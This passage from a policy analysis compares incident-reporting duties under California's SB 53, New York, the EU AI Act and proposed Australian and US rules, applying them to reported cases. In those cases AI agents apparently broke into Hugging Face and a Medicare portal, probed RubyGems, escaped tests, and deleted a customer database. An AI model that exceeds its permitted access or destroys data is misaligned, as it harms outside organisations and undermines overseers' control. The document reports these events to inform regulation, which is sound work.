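Other parts of SB 53 may fit the attack better. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It can owe up to $1 million for breaking its framework even if it has no incident to report. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and Bonta appears to have relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI.

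### Europe's broader definition, and its gap

The EU counts an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This covers much more than California's definition, since a single serious injury or ruined building could qualify. The code of practice also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

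"Serious" is still vague. Under the Commission's draft guidance, whether property damage counts as serious depends partly on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is (Taylor Wessing, 2025). But the draft covers only Article 73 and excludes incidents involving general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025), so the developers of the models behind most agents can't rely on it.

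The bigger problem is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption puts incidents like those of the summer out of the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The exemption makes some sense for a model that stays in a laboratory, but it is poorly suited to one that leaves and enters someone else's server.

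*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The argument that OpenAI had to report is probably stronger because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the day before its agents began getting into Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved. If OpenAI had used only its unreleased prototype, it could more easily have argued that the Act didn't apply.

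### Hugging Face, Medicare and a deleted database

The table shows how each rule applies to three incidents, with PocketOS as the example of a deleted customer database. The dates are based on the assumptions that OpenAI recognised on 20 July that it had played a part in the Hugging Face attack and knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August, and that Anthropic learned of the PocketOS deletion on 25 April, when Crane wrote about it.

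| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state decided no, though this is arguable. If yes, by 4 August | No | No |
| New York, if it had been in force | Same question as in California. If yes, 72 hours after OpenAI determined that it counted | No | No |
| EU, Article 73 | No, because the models weren't high-risk systems | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
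| EU, Article 55 and the code | Probably yes, by 25 July | Doubtful. If yes, by 17 August | Probably not. If yes, by 10 May |

The Medicare breach falls outside the American laws because it injured nobody, cost far less than $1 billion and apparently involved no deception of OpenAI. The European reporting duty may not apply because the model was internal and the agent read some files and wrote a small one, which may not amount to serious harm. If the code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI should have reported the breach at least 24 days before it emailed Services Australia.

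Even then, the report would have gone to the EU, not the Australian government. None of these rules requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into. Arnold and Llerena mention that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements, so Australia might eventually have heard about the breach through such an agreement.

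The PocketOS deletion falls short of a reportable incident for different reasons. The model was on the market, so the research exemption wouldn't apply, and losing a company's records could count as serious harm to property. But Railway recovered the data, which makes the harm look temporary. If the loss had been permanent, Anthropic, as the model's maker, might have had to report it. Cursor sold the agent and Railway deleted the volume, but neither would have had a duty to report under Article 55 unless it also provided a model that the article covers. SB 53 wouldn't have required a report even for a permanent loss, unless the loss was worth more than $1 billion.

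A much simpler rule would require developers to report whenever their agents enter another organisation's systems without permission. It would cover the first two incidents without anyone having to argue first about deception or catastrophe. Deleted databases would need a separate rule, since the customer has usually given the agent access.

### What companies have reported so far

According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office but did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages. Independent security researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted the site and tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim about security flaws.

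News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI filed an EU incident report on the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed the filing. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI hadn't filed one. Both stories refer to the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident Regnier meant. Regnier wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent the report, so it is impossible to judge whether it was on time.

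The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as under investigation. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient, Constantin wrote. The office can fine a company for supplying incomplete information, and in serious cases it can also ask a company to withdraw a model from the market, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office is a proper forum in Bovens's terms, and one of the few that have questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

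No authority appears to have published figures on the reports it receives or fined a company for failing to file one. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymous annual summaries of the reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An empty first summary wouldn't show whether companies are complying, because it could mean that no incidents occurred, that none met the law's definition or that companies ignored the law.

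A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this, and the attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation when Fortune (2026) asked.

### Proposals in Australia and the United States

Information Age reports that Australia's government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and that the Medicare breach has strengthened the case for it. There doesn't seem to be a public draft yet. Pearlman noted that Kwon has already backed mandatory reporting. But to have helped with the Medicare breach, an Australian law would have had to cover unreleased models tested overseas and require the developer to contact the victim directly, and copying California's definition would not have helped.

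OpenAI has made more detailed proposals in the United States. In August, in the last days of the legislative session, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It had opposed the state's earlier AI safety bill and declined to support SB 53 until the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days before OpenAI did. In September OpenAI endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature, but none of them extended SB 53 to models in training or testing.

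*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's global affairs chief, sets out the duty the company wants. A developer would have to promptly notify affected parties in writing when its model gets around another organisation's security controls and manages to "materially access, alter, or destroy" protected systems or confidential information. One important improvement on the existing laws is that the victim would hear about the incident.

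However, the wording suits OpenAI quite well. It would cover the Hugging Face incident but not the failed attempts on AIHW. OpenAI could dispute whether it covered the Medicare incident, since the portal's entry point apparently needed no password. The duty would also apply only during development and evaluation, so a seller whose finished product deleted a customer's database wouldn't have to report it. Lehane also supported federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents", but OpenAI was still working out which ones.

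Congress had passed no federal framework by September, when The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) covered OpenAI's proposal, and there's no sign that it has passed one since. A federal law could replace the state ones. OpenAI (2026) supports overriding state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Even without pre-emption, SB 53 has California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own.

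Whether replacing the state laws with a federal one would be a loss depends on how the federal law defines a "critical safety incident". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objects that OpenAI's federal blueprint leaves the term undefined. It compares this omission to the situation with CIRCIA, the American cyber-reporting law that still has no final rule. If a vague federal law overrode the state laws, developers could go years without a working duty to report.

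### Why public databases undercount

Researchers who want to count incidents now have to rely mostly on public sources. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects reports from the public, mostly news stories, and its editors group them into numbered incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from the news.

In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, which lists 29 details that a report might include, seven of them mandatory. The framework is meant to let countries compare their records, and the European Commission aims to align its own reporting with it. The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. A category like that would suit agents that escape from a test but are caught before they cause harm, which California's definition mostly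 leaves out. But companies are not required to use the framework.

Public databases undercount incidents because somebody must first notice the incident, recognise that an AI agent was responsible, make it public and attract enough attention for a journalist or volunteer to record it. The Medicare breach almost went unnoticed. Many businesses that lose data to a coding agent would also prefer that their customers never find out, and Crane's story spread partly because he was willing to be embarrassed.

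A database built from public reports would probably also have missed many of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to California, because the company had published only 19 cases by mid-October.

These databases can also overcount, since news stories sometimes repeat claims that turn out to be wrong. They help identify what kinds of failure happen, but not how often agents fail, because nobody publishes how many tasks agents perform.

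### Objections to broader duties

Broad reporting duties could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. OpenAI's search for past incidents covers billions of agent runs. If agents tried to get past a barrier in one run in a million and companies had to report every attempt, two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports, most of them about minor events. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity problem at AI companies.

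This is a good reason not to require a report of every attempt, but a weaker objection to requiring reports of incidents that affect outsiders. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, and an agency could read a few hundred short reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a brief notice first and the details later, or combine less urgent incidents into periodic reports. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the definition as they learn which reports are useful.

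Reports could also reveal security weaknesses. A description of how an agent got into a government portal would help criminals, particularly before the flaw was fixed. To address this, California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though its emergency office can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. But secrecy also prevents other companies from learning from the reports. A sensible compromise would be to tell the victim at once, keep the technical details confidential until the flaw is fixed, and then publish a summary.

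Companies may also fear that a report will help somebody sue them. The Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That reassures companies about the AI Office more than about the courts, since a claimant could still use the facts in a report. Arlen's point that penalties can discourage companies from looking for incidents is a stronger objection. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never checks its records never has to report. A minimum monitoring requirement, which OpenAI's proposal for California included, would reduce this problem.

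The burden on small companies is the easiest objection to answer, at least for developers. SB 53 applies only to those that train extremely large models, and legislators raised the revenue threshold for its heavier duties from $100 million in an earlier draft to $500 million. A developer that can train such a model has the resources to fill in a four-item form. Extending the duty to deployers would be harder, because a five-person business using a coding agent may not know whether the agent, its own settings or its hosting company caused a loss. The company that sells the agent could find out more easily, but current American incident-reporting laws impose no duties on it unless it also trains a frontier model.
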